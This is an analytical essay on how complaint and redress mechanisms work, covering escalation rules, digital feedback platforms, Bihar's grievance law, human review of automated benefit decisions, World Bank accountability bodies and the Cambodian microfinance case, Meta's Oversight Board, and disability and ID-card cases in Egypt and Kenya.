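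If the clock for escalating a complaint stops whenever an officer replies, she can prevent escalation by sending an empty reply on the last day. The clock should run until she makes a decision or delivers the remedy, and the complainant should be able to dispute a claim that she has done so. A complaint should also skip any level that could not grant what the person asks. If only a committee in the capital can reopen the compensation list, the family's claim should not have to spend 30 days in the district office first. A complaint about the officer who would normally handle it should bypass her too.

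Extra levels make complaints take longer and can lead people to give up. The invented road agency might have committees for the village, the union council, the district and the project, each with 30 working days to decide. A complaint that needs the top committee could take 120 working days, or nearly six months. If 70% of complainants persisted at each of the three steps up, only about 34 in 100 would reach that committee (0.7³ = 0.343). Automatic escalation would bring it all 100 complaints, which it would need the capacity to handle, but would not shorten the wait.

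The World Bank's 2023 checklist says several levels may be appropriate, such as local committees below one in the project's head office. A local level makes sense if it can settle most cases itself. One of Pfeil and Agarwal's interviewees wanted a single step between the complaint and whoever is accountable for it.

The highest level also needs some leverage over the levels below it. In a conflict-affected country in the Middle East and North Africa, an agency agreed to set up a grievance mechanism but did nothing. The Bank's project team wrote to the agency, took the matter to the ministry and lowered the project's performance rating, but the agency still did not act. Senior managers at the Bank then pressed the issue repeatedly, and the mechanism opened two years late. The Bank could threaten to stop paying out the loan, which a villager with a complaint cannot do.

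### Twenty-three digital platforms

Governments and charities have built many websites and text-message services that let people report a broken pipe or an absent teacher. Peixoto and Fox (2016), in *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?*, compared 23 of them, mostly in developing countries. They rated the response to a platform as high if the authorities acted on at least half of what people submitted, medium if the authorities acted on 20 to 50%, and low if the share was below 20%. When no such figure was available, they judged the platform against its own goals.

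Of the 23 platforms rated, seven got a high response, four a medium one and twelve a low one or none. A government body ran or was a partner in all seven that got a high response. Eight platforms attracted more than 100,000 submissions or participants, but only three of those got a high response. Uganda's U-Report, a text-message poll with about 299,000 registered users, was meant to inform members of parliament, but an evaluation found no systematic effect on policy or on the members' behaviour.

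Government involvement did not guarantee a response. Indonesia's official complaint system, LAPOR, answered 8% of reports. In Pakistan, the Punjab government contacted nearly a million users of public services to ask about their treatment and any bribes, and took about 6,000 administrative actions as a result, mostly warnings. Civil service rules limited what managers could do to their staff, and some officials had entered false phone numbers for the people they served.

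The Kenyan water system MajiVoice did much better, and the time taken to resolve a complaint fell by half. Most complainants did not notice its technology, since three quarters came in person and fewer than 3% used text messages or the internet. Staff attached each complaint to a work order that managers could track until the repair was done. The regulator could take legal action against water companies that missed its standards.

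Peixoto and Fox conclude that these platforms mostly help managers who already want to respond, and have rarely made unwilling ones care. Their sample supports this only loosely, because it is small and leaves out platforms with too little evidence to rate, and because governments may prefer to join projects that were going to work anyway. Some ratings also rest on the operators' own figures. Rio de Janeiro's service reported that it had solved 99% of complaints, but user satisfaction was 74%. Another Brazilian platform, on which residents of Rio Grande do Sul vote for public investments, was rated highly because the state budgeted for all the winning projects, though it had built only some of them.

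### Hearings in Bihar and information requests in India

Some Indian states have set legal deadlines for handling complaints. Bihar's Right to Public Grievance Redressal Act, in force since 5 June 2016, gives people a right to a hearing, a chance of redress and notice of the outcome within 60 working days, according to the Government of Bihar's *About Acts* page. The complaint receipt includes the hearing date. *Empowering Citizens Through A Legal Right To Public Grievance Redress*, published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, reports that the right covers more than 100 million people and that any centre in the state must accept any complaint.

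The hearing is important because an official who could once have written "the decision stands" must now defend it with documents. According to OECD OPSI (2018), the public authority receives notice and must produce its evidence at the hearing. The hearing officer then issues an order with reasons, and the law provides a penalty for ignoring it. This gives the officer authority, information and a timetable, though an order does not by itself add money to a department's budget.

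The Act's text on Indian Kanoon, a website of Indian legal documents, excludes civil servants' employment disputes, requests for information and any matter over which a court or tribunal has jurisdiction. On a strict reading, that last exclusion could cover many land disputes.

The Government of Bihar says it passed the law to achieve actual redress instead of "procedural disposal". It also reports that a small minority of complainants said their cases were not redressed although official records listed them as "Disposed", and it gives no reason for the mismatch. The government is not a neutral judge of its own law, and an independent evaluation would need to ask a sample of complainants, some months after the order, whether they had received what the officer awarded.

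Fox describes an experiment on another Indian law, the Right to Information Act. The participants were poor people applying for ration cards, which entitle a household to subsidised food. Officials ignored most people who simply applied. Those who also filed a request under the Act, asking about the status of their application and the usual processing time, consistently got their cards. Bribery was the only other method that worked as well. The Act allows small fines for officials who don't comply, and the researchers suspected that officials worried about their chances of promotion. The office could already issue the cards, and the request gave officials a reason to do so.

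### Committed officials or good rules?

Perhaps the design of these mechanisms matters less than the people in charge. The governor of Fez may have been a capable man who wanted the project to succeed. At the Central Asian hydropower scheme with the walk-in offices, the quality of the work fell sharply after the head of the project unit changed. Fox notes that report cards on public services in Bangalore had their greatest effect only after the election of a responsive chief minister. India's national rural employment law provides for public hearings on how officials spend the money, but the results differed between two states applying it. Andhra Pradesh used a disciplined civil service to hold the hearings widely, while in Rajasthan local politicians blocked the state government's efforts.

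A country's politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Pfeil and Agarwal found that World Bank projects within one country can differ a great deal in how well they handle complaints. The individuals who run each project could still explain those differences. The ration-card study is the best answer to this objection, because its applicants faced the same system under the same politicians, and a change in how they applied was enough to change what officials did.

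The South Asian regulation needed political will to get through the cabinet, but once it was in force, even an unenthusiastic committee member could raise a payment without asking anyone for a favour. Such a power seems likely to survive a change of leadership better than a governor's goodwill, but none of these cases shows whether it does. A study could test this by following projects with and without a legal mandate through a change of director and comparing the number of remedies before and after.

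### What a human reviewer needs

The same four parts of power apply when a person reviews an automated decision. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a US government system can reach a wrong decision about someone. The table adds what a reviewer would need to correct each kind of mistake.

| What went wrong | What the reviewer must see | What she must be able to do |
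|---|---|---|
| The data about the person are wrong or incomplete | The data the program used, and the person's own evidence | Correct the record and decide again |
| The data are accurate but irrelevant | Which facts affected the result | Disregard them |
| The program does not follow the law or the agency's rules | The legal rule beside the program's version of it | Apply the legal rule, whatever the program's result |
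| An official misread the program's recommendation | What the screen showed, and what the official did | Replace the official's decision |
| The program gives probabilities and makes some errors even when it works as intended | Its error rate, and the facts of this case | Overrule it without having to prove a fault |

The program refused the kitchen worker because it counted four months' pay as one, which is against the agency's rules. Her payroll record is accurate, so a reviewer who sees only "monthly income: too high" would check the figure against the record, find that it matches and confirm the refusal. To correct the decision, the reviewer needs to see how the program counted the pay and needs permission to count it properly.

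Landau and colleagues also recommend that a system be able to reproduce a decision when the person challenges it, with the same inputs giving the same output. The agency therefore has to keep records and old versions of the program. Otherwise, if it updated the software in June, a reviewer in July could not tell how the agency had reached a refusal in May. The recommendations are informed advice from a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates, which did not test whether reviewers with these records make better decisions.

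Reviewers can do this only if they have enough time. Reading the worker's refusal, her payslips, her employer's letter and the rule on back pay might take 45 minutes, so a reviewer with six hours a day for such work could do eight cases. If the agency assigns a reviewer 60 cases a day, that leaves six minutes for each, about enough to check that the number on the letter matches the number on the screen. The agency would need eight reviewers to do 60 cases a day properly.

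A reviewer with full legal authority to overrule the program still has a reason to agree with it if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, especially when 50 more cases are waiting. An agency could remove that reason by asking for a short explanation either way.

### How often reviewers correct mistakes

The most useful measure of human review is the share of a program's wrong decisions that reviewers correct. Agencies can more easily count how often reviewers overrule the program, but that number doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers miss. For example, reviewers at two agencies might overrule 3% of refusals, always correctly. If 3% of the program's refusals are wrong at the first agency and 10% at the second, the first agency's reviewers catch every mistake while the second's miss seven out of ten.

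Michigan's unemployment agency reversed nearly 10,000 fraud findings in which an employee had played some part, so employee involvement had not prevented those wrong accusations. The agency reversed these findings at about half the rate of fully automated ones. Employees may therefore have prevented some errors, but they may also have handled different kinds of case.

The Michigan figures still don't give a correction rate, because they leave out any accusations that employees dropped before they became findings. Employees would have caught about half of the errors that reached them if they had stopped 10,000 wrong accusations, but one in eleven if they had stopped 1,000.

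Human decisions can be wrong too. Staff reviewing claims by hand made most of the mistakes that the inspector general found in Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to pay.

The judges in the Massachusetts unemployment trial heard each case afresh and had much more of what a reviewer needs. Workers won about two thirds of their appeals against the agency's refusals. That figure can't be used to predict the results of appeals against automated decisions, because human adjusters made the refusals and the workers chose to appeal. But it does show that reviewers will often overturn an agency's decisions when the procedure equips them to.

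An agency could measure how often its reviewers correct errors by putting cases with known errors into their ordinary queue. It could give some reviewers ten minutes and others an hour, or ask some to reach their own view before they see the program's answer. It would also have to include correct decisions, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error.

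## Independence from the body that made the decision

A reviewer at the benefits agency may have the authority, money, time and records to correct the refusal of the kitchen worker's claim, but still uphold it because the manager who decides the reviewer's promotion approved the rule on back pay. A reviewer is independent to the extent that she is free from the influence of the people whose decision she reviews. This depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss her, whom she reports to, and who can overrule her.

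The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lends to companies and invests in them. Its complaints body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), reports to IFC's Board of Executive Directors. CAO is therefore independent of IFC's managers but not of the Board, which can reject its findings and did so in June 2026.

### Independence and power

Independence says nothing about whether a reviewer can change a decision. The benefits agency can illustrate all four combinations:

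| | Can change the decision | Cannot change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the agency | The caseworker's manager | A call-centre worker |
| Does not work for the agency | A judge hearing an appeal | An ombudsman who can only recommend |

Suppose a clerk enters another woman's wages in the kitchen worker's file, and the program also misreads the kitchen worker's back pay. The manager will probably fix the clerk's mistake the same day, since it costs the agency one payment and embarrasses nobody senior. If he admits that the program is wrong about back pay, he may have to reopen hundreds of refusals made under a rule he approved. The call-centre worker can apologise but cannot correct either mistake. The ombudsman has no reason to protect the rule and may criticise both mistakes, but the agency doesn't have to act on his criticism. The judge can correct both, some months later.

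Independence matters most where the body that made a mistake has a lot to lose by admitting it. Bodies do reverse their own decisions, as Medicare Advantage insurers did in most appeals. Michigan's unemployment agency admitted mistakes in its automated fraud findings, which was much more embarrassing, but it did not finish reviewing them until after it settled a federal lawsuit.

### From eligibility to monitoring

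Staff at an independent accountability mechanism first check whether a complaint is eligible, meaning within the mechanism's remit. At CAO, they then assess the case and ask both sides whether they want to negotiate. If both agree, the case goes to dispute resolution, where a mediator works with them towards a settlement. If either refuses, it goes to compliance, where staff decide whether to investigate possible breaches of IFC's own environmental and social policies. When investigators find a breach and related harm, IFC's managers normally write an action plan, the Board approves it, and CAO monitors what IFC does.

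The World Bank's Inspection Panel has a narrower role, because it can report breaches but not recommend remedies. Since 2020 it has been able to check whether managers carried out an action plan, but only in some cases and with the Board's approval.

A complaint about small loans in Cambodia shows how long the full process can take. The dates come from CAO's case page, *Cambodia*, and from the investigation and management reports.

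| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Two Cambodian organisations complain on behalf of 18 borrowers |
| September 2022 | The extended assessment ends without agreement to mediate |
| June 2023 | CAO decides to investigate |
| June to July 2023 | IFC asks the Board to review that decision, then withdraws the request |
| October 2025 | CAO sends IFC its findings |
| February 2026 | IFC's managers reply |
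| June 2026 | The Board decides |

The borrowers waited four years and four months for a decision. Monitoring had not yet started, and at these bodies it usually takes longer than everything before it.

### What 2,270 complaints produced

The only system-wide count of results is Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?*, published in November 2025. It covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 such bodies through 2022. The researchers searched the public documents for commitments, meaning explicit promises by a bank or its client to correct or prevent harm, and held 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints.

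Of the complaints that the bodies had closed, 15% led to an identifiable commitment and 10% led to at least one recorded as completed. The study's own totals differ slightly, but the general picture is the same. One chapter gives 255 of 1,796 closed complaints with a commitment (14%) and an appendix gives 280 of 2,147 (13%), probably because the chapter leaves out the European Investment Bank, whose records were too thin to use.

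Only 448 of the 1,796 closed complaints, one in four, were found eligible. Some of the others presumably concerned matters outside the body's remit, but Accountability Counsel doubts that all the bodies apply their eligibility rules consistently and fairly. About 73% of eligible complaints led to an investigation report or a mediated agreement, and more than 80% of those led to at least one commitment.

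Many commitments then stalled before they were delivered. The records list 900 of 1,758 (51%) as completed. About 6% were cancelled, and 12% remained unfinished when monitoring ended. Banks sometimes lose their influence by withdrawing from a project. The Asian Development Bank cancelled its loan for a sewage project in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, after residents complained about how the project had taken their land. It then had no leverage over the government, which still owed the residents redress.

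A completed commitment may also give the complainant nothing. Of the 900, 203 changed a bank's policies, procedures, manuals or staff training, while 35 paid cash and eight provided land. Dispute resolution produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures. Someone who wants money for a lost field should probably try mediation, if the other side will agree to it.

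A remedy often counts as completed because the bank says so. After the Inspection Panel investigated the resettlement of Maasai families for the Olkaria geothermal project in Kenya, World Bank managers reported that they had finished every action, including five extra houses. Residents told researchers that 14 families had needed houses, and alleged that the client had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say the work was done. Along Nepal's Khimti line, a villager said the records showed a payment of two million rupees to someone who had received 20,000. Nobody has tested these allegations, but independent monitoring could. In Morocco, a complainant over the Marrakech to Agadir motorway said monitoring had made the client listen.

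Accountability Counsel, an advocacy group that supports communities with complaints, wants banks to provide more remedy. Its views are less likely to affect the main count than the interviews, because the count is based on the banks' documents. Those documents could bias the result in either direction, since they may overstate what banks delivered but leave out confidential agreements and informally settled problems. The Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it.

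The interviews are weaker evidence of how common a problem is. People reported retaliation, violence or threats in 84% of the 25 cases. But the researchers mostly reached communities that already had an organisation's support, and they left out some people for whom reliving events would have been too painful. The researchers also found that outsiders can reduce the danger. In the Bujagali dam case in Uganda, a strongly worded letter from the World Bank to its client ended the intimidation at once.

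### The banks' own account

The World Bank Group's Boards commissioned a review of their three complaints bodies while considering whether to merge them. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) concludes that all three are "operating effectively" overall, with distinct strengths and some limitations. The reviewers assessed the bodies on seven criteria, mostly from the UN Guiding Principles, and added one on whether each body contributes to remedial action.

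The reviewers drew on nine recent cases, interviews with people on all sides, earlier reviews and their own experience. They did not calculate how many complainants received a remedy. They also used CAO's surveys from 23 dispute resolution cases between 2017 and 2024, in which community members and IFC's clients both rated the process and its results at roughly 7 to 8 out of 10. Supporting organisations rated them lower, at roughly 5 to 7.

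These findings and Accountability Counsel's can both be true, because people who reach a mediator may be content with the result even though most complainants never reach one. The Task Force agreed that access was poor at all three bodies. Borrowers and clients have no duty to tell people that the bodies exist, and many complainants do not know the World Bank Group is paying for the project. The reviewers also found the Inspection Panel's admission rules more complex and restrictive than those of similar bodies at other banks. According to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), the Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, fewer than six a year since its creation in 1993.

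### The dispute over Cambodian microfinance

The 18 Cambodian borrowers had taken small loans from one or more of six lenders in which IFC had invested directly or through funds. They said the lenders' staff had pressed them to borrow more than they could repay, and then to sell land or take children out of school to keep up the payments. They asked CAO to keep their names secret because they feared reprisals.

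CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) upheld much of the complaint. IFC's Sustainability Policy requires it to seek to ensure that the activities it finances meet environmental and social standards. CAO found that IFC knew of the risks in Cambodia's microfinance sector but regarded harm to borrowers as outside that policy, so it did not make the lenders identify and protect vulnerable borrowers. CAO linked these failures to the complainants' loss of land and livelihoods, shortage of food, and fear.

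All six lenders had a policy for handling complaints, but borrowers told CAO that staff sometimes used the process to gather facts to intimidate or discredit them.

IFC's managers accepted that the harm was serious, but in their *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026), they denied that the Sustainability Policy covered it. The two sides disagreed on three points of interpretation and one of fact.

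- The activity that IFC supports. IFC argued that this is whatever the borrower does with the money. If she plants a field of cassava, the policy covers the effects of the cassava on neighbours and workers, and separate client protection principles cover the loan. CAO held that the policy also covers how the lenders lend and collect.
- The policy's silence about borrowers. IFC pointed out that the policy defines social impacts as those on the "surrounding community and workers" and never lists customers. CAO replied that the framework covers every social risk it does not specifically exclude. The policy also commits IFC to keeping the costs of development from falling disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, and many microfinance borrowers are poor.
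- CAO's role. IFC argued that a body set up to check compliance cannot widen a policy and then find past investments in breach of the wider version. CAO considered that it was applying the existing text.
- Supervision. IFC stated that it visits lenders every year and monitors whether they keep to the client protection principles. CAO found that IFC did not monitor this once it had approved an investment.

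The policy's definition and practice elsewhere give IFC's reading some support. IFC's managers noted that the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development limit consumer protection under such policies to product safety, although the European Investment Bank has taken a broader approach since 2022. CAO's reading fits the policy's purpose better, and a list of what IFC will not finance mentions microfinance by name. Visit reports and interviews with credit officers could settle the disagreement over supervision, which does not depend on how anyone reads the policy.

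On 23 June 2026 the Board sided with management. According to IFC (2026), there had been "no policy noncompliance", but the Board approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants. IFC will hire a facilitator to help them get their loans restructured, repayments deferred or interest adjusted. It will also help them use Cambodia's existing complaint channels and support the creation of a financial ombudsman there. CAO will monitor the plan.

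CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced on 25 June that she would resign, effective 1 August. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026), she wrote that she had decided to step down in the wake of the Board's decision, and did not argue the case further. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) contrasted the Board's statement with the extensive harm that CAO had documented. Dooley (2026) reported in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report* that more than 60 non-profits and experts called the decision "a dangerous precedent".

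The Board went further in instructions that CAO (2026) published in July, telling CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the Board had discussed the policy. CAO listed ten related cases, nine from Cambodia and one from Rwanda. The Board also asked CAO to find out whether 11 other complainants in Cambodia would accept the same support "without pursuing an investigation". The offer may help them sooner, but an investigation might have shown what IFC should have done for other borrowers.

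The Board can reasonably claim the right to interpret its own policy. But it also approves IFC's investments, so it was ruling on whether its own institution had failed. By also suspending the related cases, it decided which complaints CAO could hear. When IFC updates the framework, the Board will consider whether it should cover any consumer protection.

The Board does not reject everything CAO finds. On 10 July CAO announced that the Board had approved an action plan after CAO's investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan. In the Cambodian case, the investigation probably helped bring about an offer of relief even though the Board rejected its conclusion. IFC's managers first met the complainants in November 2025, a month after receiving CAO's report. The complainants had declined to engage before then.

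### Reforms at the World Bank Group

The Boards approved the merger of the three complaints bodies two weeks before the IFC Board rejected the Cambodian findings. They promised "non-regression", meaning that the new body's rules will not weaken existing protections. The World Bank left the rules to be written later, with consultation. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), a commentary on the vote, questions the claim that the merger strengthens accountability.

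In October the new body's policy was still in development, while IFC was reviewing its Sustainability Framework. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026) notes that the framework will determine which of IFC's responsibilities the merged body can examine. The Boards could therefore reduce what people can complain about by narrowing the framework, even if they kept every procedural protection. Microfinance is an immediate test, because the Bank is planning more of it. Ekdawi (2026), in *World Bank Group Doubles Down on Risky Strategy Despite Microlending Gaps*, warned that expansion in volatile places without strong safeguards could expose vulnerable communities to financial harm.

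Other agreements also limit where people can complain. When two development banks share a project, some now apply only one bank's standards, and affected people can then use only that bank's complaints body. Two advocates describe this arrangement in a TriplePundit opinion piece, *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026). They also object that the Board removed access to CAO for people affected by a hydropower project in Bhutan that the Bank's public and private arms both finance. The Bank sees shared standards as a way to avoid duplication. A family with a complaint might find one body simpler than two, if that body offers at least the same rights.

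### Complaints to managers and complaints to outsiders

Project managers can act quickly because they have the files and control the budget. They can pay a family before it has sold its cattle to buy food, and they may also stop the same mistake on the next stretch of road while the surveyors are still at work. An outsider has to gather the facts first and then usually has to persuade the managers to act.

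Outside reviewers are more likely to examine a mistake that managers want to defend, and they can draw out offers that managers would not otherwise make. In a later Cambodian case, the complainants said that local grievance channels had not worked. CAO's *Cambodia* page on the case reports that ACLEDA, one of the six lenders, settled its part directly while CAO was assessing the complaint. The other lender involved, Hattha Bank, agreed to mediation. One case cannot show that CAO's involvement caused the settlement, but ACLEDA had the means to settle before CAO got involved. The case is on the list of those related to the Board's suspension.

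The obvious answer is to let managers try first and send unresolved complaints to an outsider. Whether this works depends on how many people carry on. Suppose that 100 families have valid complaints against the road agency. Its managers correct 60 within two months, and an outside body corrects 80% of the complaints it hears. The total is then

60 + 0.8 × 40 × *q*

where *q* is the share of the other 40 families who go on to the outside body. If they all do, 92 families get a correction. If only a quarter do, 68 get one. Had all 100 gone straight to the outside body, it would have corrected 80, so the two-step system corrects fewer mistakes whenever *q* is below 62.5%. Automatic referral would solve that problem, as long as families could refuse it. The comparison flatters the outside body, though, because 100 families would rarely find their way to it, and some would run out of money during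 a wait of several years.

The Inspection Panel has defended its rule that complainants must go to management first, arguing that without it the Panel could receive a flood of cases that the management-run Grievance Redress Service now handles. The Task Force rejected the idea that the Panel should be a last resort, noting that most comparable bodies no longer work that way.

Existing evidence cannot show whether people get more remedy from managers or from outsiders. Accountability Counsel counted only complaints to independent bodies. People the Task Force interviewed complained that the Grievance Redress Service was not transparent about its procedures and cases. Even with full records, a simple comparison would be misleading, because managers probably receive more of the easy complaints.

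A fairer test would copy the inspector general's audit of US insurers. Outside reviewers could re-decide a random sample of complaints closed by the Grievance Redress Service and visit the complainants to check what they had received. This would show the share of valid complaints that managers had wrongly rejected, but it would miss people who had never complained.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the EU's dispute bodies

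Social media companies use software to make many initial decisions about what to remove. A user whose post is removed can appeal to the company. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding such complaints by automated means alone, but the reviewer still works for the company. Two kinds of outside body now hear further appeals, and they differ in independence and power.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened its Oversight Board in October 2020. The company pays for the Board through a trust. It also chose the first co-chairs, who then worked with Meta to select other members. The Board picks its own cases. Meta has to carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law, but it only has to consider and answer the Board's policy recommendations.

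Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to any certified out-of-court body. A national regulator certifies the body after checking that it is independent of platforms and users, including financially, and that its reviewers' pay does not depend on the outcome. Platforms pay most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform does not have to follow its decision.

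| | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Who can disregard the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAO | The Boards appoint its head | The World Bank Group | The Board |
| Oversight Board | At first, Meta and the co-chairs it had chosen | Meta, through a trust | Meta on policy, but not on a single post |
| EU dispute bodies | The body itself, subject to certification | Mostly the platforms | The platform |

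The EU bodies are formally more independent of the companies than the Oversight Board is. The Board has more power over the posts it considers, but it considers very few. Its annual report for 2021 lists more than a million appeals and 20 decisions since it opened, or about one decision for every 50,000 appeals. The Board overturned Meta in 14 of the 20, but that 70% is not an estimate of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board looks for difficult and important cases. Users whose cases it did not choose got no independent review from it, although policy changes that followed its decisions might have helped some of them.

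The EU bodies can take ordinary disputes, so they could reach many more people. Their reversal rates will also need careful interpretation, because if a body rules for the user whenever a platform fails to send the deleted post, its rate will partly measure how well the platform cooperates. Users choose which body hears their dispute, which could favour bodies known for siding with users.

The share of rulings that platforms carry out matters more, since platforms are free to ignore the rulings. Article 24 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish that share, along with the number of disputes, their outcomes and the median time they took. Accountability Counsel found that none of the 16 development-bank bodies systematically reports outcomes in this way.

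## Correcting the rule as well as the single decision

A reviewer who overturns the kitchen worker's refusal has helped one person, but the program will go on refusing other applicants whose employers pay late. To correct the rule, the agency has to change whatever produced the mistake, which may be a line of code, a form, an instruction to staff or staff training. A new rule does nothing for people already refused unless the agency also reviews its old decisions and corrects the wrong ones without waiting for complaints.

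Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, 400 of them because of the back-pay rule. If complaints correct 4.3% of wrong refusals, as in the earlier example, they help about 17 of those 400. After three years, the rule has caused 1,200 wrong refusals, and complaints have corrected about 52. Rewriting the rule would then prevent 400 wrong refusals a year, but only a search of the old files would reach the 1,148 people whose refusals were never corrected.

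### From complaints to a changed rule

Someone first has to sort the complaints into useful categories. A clerk might file the kitchen worker's complaint under "income", together with typing errors and undeclared second jobs. The agency needs to record why the decision was wrong, which it learns only when it closes the case. The weaknesses Pfeil and Agarwal found in World Bank projects included missing categories, piecemeal tracking and monitoring too superficial to guide decisions.

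The next step is to look for patterns, which requires figures on applicants as well as complainants. For example, 30 of the 75 complaints upheld this year (40%) might have come from people with a lump sum in their pay records. That would mean little if 40% of all applicants had one. If only 2% did, such people would be 20 times as common among the upheld complaints as among applicants, and somebody should find out why.

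A pattern can have several causes. The program may misread lump sums, employers may report them under the wrong date, or caseworkers may fail to ask about them. An analyst has to read files and talk to the staff involved to find the right one. The agency then needs to assign a named person to fix it, with a deadline and authority over the program, because the complaints officer can rarely change the software. It should then check whether there are fewer complaints with that cause.

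### Disability assessments in Egypt

Egypt's Karama programme pays a monthly benefit to poor people who are elderly, orphaned or severely disabled. Applicants with a disability have to pass a medical assessment. Between February 2018 and June 2020, the programme received 273,493 grievances about the results, and 99,951 of the applicants (37%) qualified on reassessment. Karama had 838,921 disabled recipients in November 2020, according to the World Bank's *Takaful and Karama* (2020), so the successful complaints equalled about 12% of that number. At the rate of 450 Egyptian pounds a month that Pfeil and Agarwal give, those decisions were worth about 45 million pounds a month.

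Besides correcting the cases, staff at the Ministry of Social Solidarity analysed the applicants' data to see why the programme had excluded them, visited the assessment sites, and traced the problem to the first medical examination. They then proposed new training for physicians on assessing disability. The ministry had the data, the access and a reason to act, since the programme existed to pay these people.

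Pfeil and Agarwal write that complaints and wrongful exclusions fell drastically as a result, but give no figures. No later count of wrong assessments appears to be public. A fall in complaints alone would not show that wrong assessments had fallen. In the invented table below, complaints drop from 20,000 to 8,000 for three different reasons.

| | Before training | Doctors make fewer mistakes | Fewer people apply | People give up complaining |
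|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Complaints | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Complaints per 100 refusals | 40 | 27 | 40 | 16 |
| Share of complaints upheld | 37% | 15% | 37% | 37% |

A fall in complaints is a success only if it comes from doctors making fewer mistakes. Complaints can also fall because fewer people can apply, as in the Philippine cash-transfer programme, where requests to join almost vanished after the programme froze registration. The ministry could distinguish the causes by publishing refusals and reversals beside complaints, and could get a better answer by having a second doctor re-examine a random sample of the people refused.

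It also matters which complaints the analysts see. The World Bank's 2020 page lists 406,186 grievances received through the programme's website and call centre, while Pfeil and Agarwal report 1.17 million grievances in total since 2015. People probably made the rest in other ways, such as in person. An analyst who saw only the website and call-centre complaints could have missed most of the total.

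Disability assessment in Egypt still had problems in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Egypt Barriers to Work for People with Disabilities* (2026) describes waits of a year or longer for a disability card, expensive medical tests and, according to activists, criteria that the ministry sometimes applies restrictively. Zawia3's *Egypt's Disabled Citizens Pay Thousands to Prove Permanent Illnesses* reports similar rejections and a complaint that there is no effective way to reach officials. The card is separate from the Karama benefit, so these problems don't show that the training failed, but they do show a limit to what training can achieve. A better-trained doctor applies the definition of disability more accurately, so if the definition is too narrow, she will turn people away more consistently.

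### Identity cards in Kenya

Egyptian officials wanted to find and fix a mistake, but Kenyan officials who vetted applicants for identity cards were doing what the government intended, so the evidence against the practice had to come from outside.

Most Kenyans get an identity card within a few weeks. But members of some minorities, including Nubians and Kenyan Somalis, had to go before a vetting committee of local officials, security personnel and village elders, who might ask for their grandparents' documents. The practice grew out of the Shifta War of 1963 to 1967, when Somali separatists fought to join Somalia. Namati's *Kenya Abolishes ID Vetting, Ending Decades of Discrimination* estimates that 5 million people could not get a card without facing a committee. Without a card, a person can't get a phone line, take many formal jobs or register a child's birth.

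From 2012, paralegals from several Kenyan organisations that Namati supports helped people prepare for the interviews and follow up their applications. Mariam Ramadhan, a Nubian woman, had applied at least five times since she was 18. She went to the Nubian Rights Forum in 2014, learned the law, used it at her next interview and received her card in late 2020, aged 38. By 2025, about 30,000 people had obtained identity cards with a paralegal's help, but that was only 0.6% of the 5 million.

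The paralegals also recorded how long each application took, which documents officials demanded and what the committee asked. One applicant who waits six years may have been unlucky, but thousands of records can show that officials treat some groups differently from others. Namati's *Building Community Power Through the Legal Empowerment Cycle* (2025) describes the general method of solving people's immediate problems, using the lessons from those cases to press for a change in the law, and then helping people use the new law.

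Many clients had to see the pattern for themselves before they would campaign. Namati's *Speaking with One Voice* (2025) says that most thought they had "fallen through the cracks", and that some regarded the exclusion of other ethnic groups as justified. Paralegals held meetings where people from different communities compared experiences, and asked every client to join a campaign, which became #MyIDMyRight. Communities challenged a planned digital identity system in court and in public, arguing that it would lock in the old exclusions. The High Court halted the system, and the government reformed part of it before restarting it with new protections. In 2022, the organisation Haki na Sheria won a promise of 14,000 cards for Kenyans whom the state had wrongly registered as refugees, and has since delivered nearly all of them.

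President William Ruto promised in May 2024 to end vetting, and on 5 February 2025 he signed a decree abolishing the extra committees. The paralegals' records show that, before the decree, paralegals had accompanied tens of thousands of people through the process and the campaign had evidence of unequal treatment to present, but they cannot show why the president signed.

There are other explanations. Kujenga Amani's *President Ruto's Decision to Scrap National ID Vetting for Kenyan Somalis* (2025) points to Ruto's falling popularity after the youth protests of 2024, his loss of support in central Kenya after his deputy's impeachment, and the more than 600,000 registered voters in the three mainly Somali counties. An election is due in 2027. The courts were also pressing the government. JURIST's *Kenya high court affirms citizenship rights of Somali Kenyan nationals* reports that in January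 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled for Kenyan Somalis wrongly listed as refugees and ordered the state to remove their names from its refugee databases within 60 days.

The order of events helps a little. Ruto made his promise before the protests of June 2024 and the impeachment that October, so they cannot explain the promise, though they may explain why he kept it. His party had listed identity-card discrimination in its platform for the 2022 election, which could mean that the campaign against it had already had an effect, or that the party was courting the same voters. Both could be true, because a politician looking for votes needs to know what voters want, and the campaign had made that clear.

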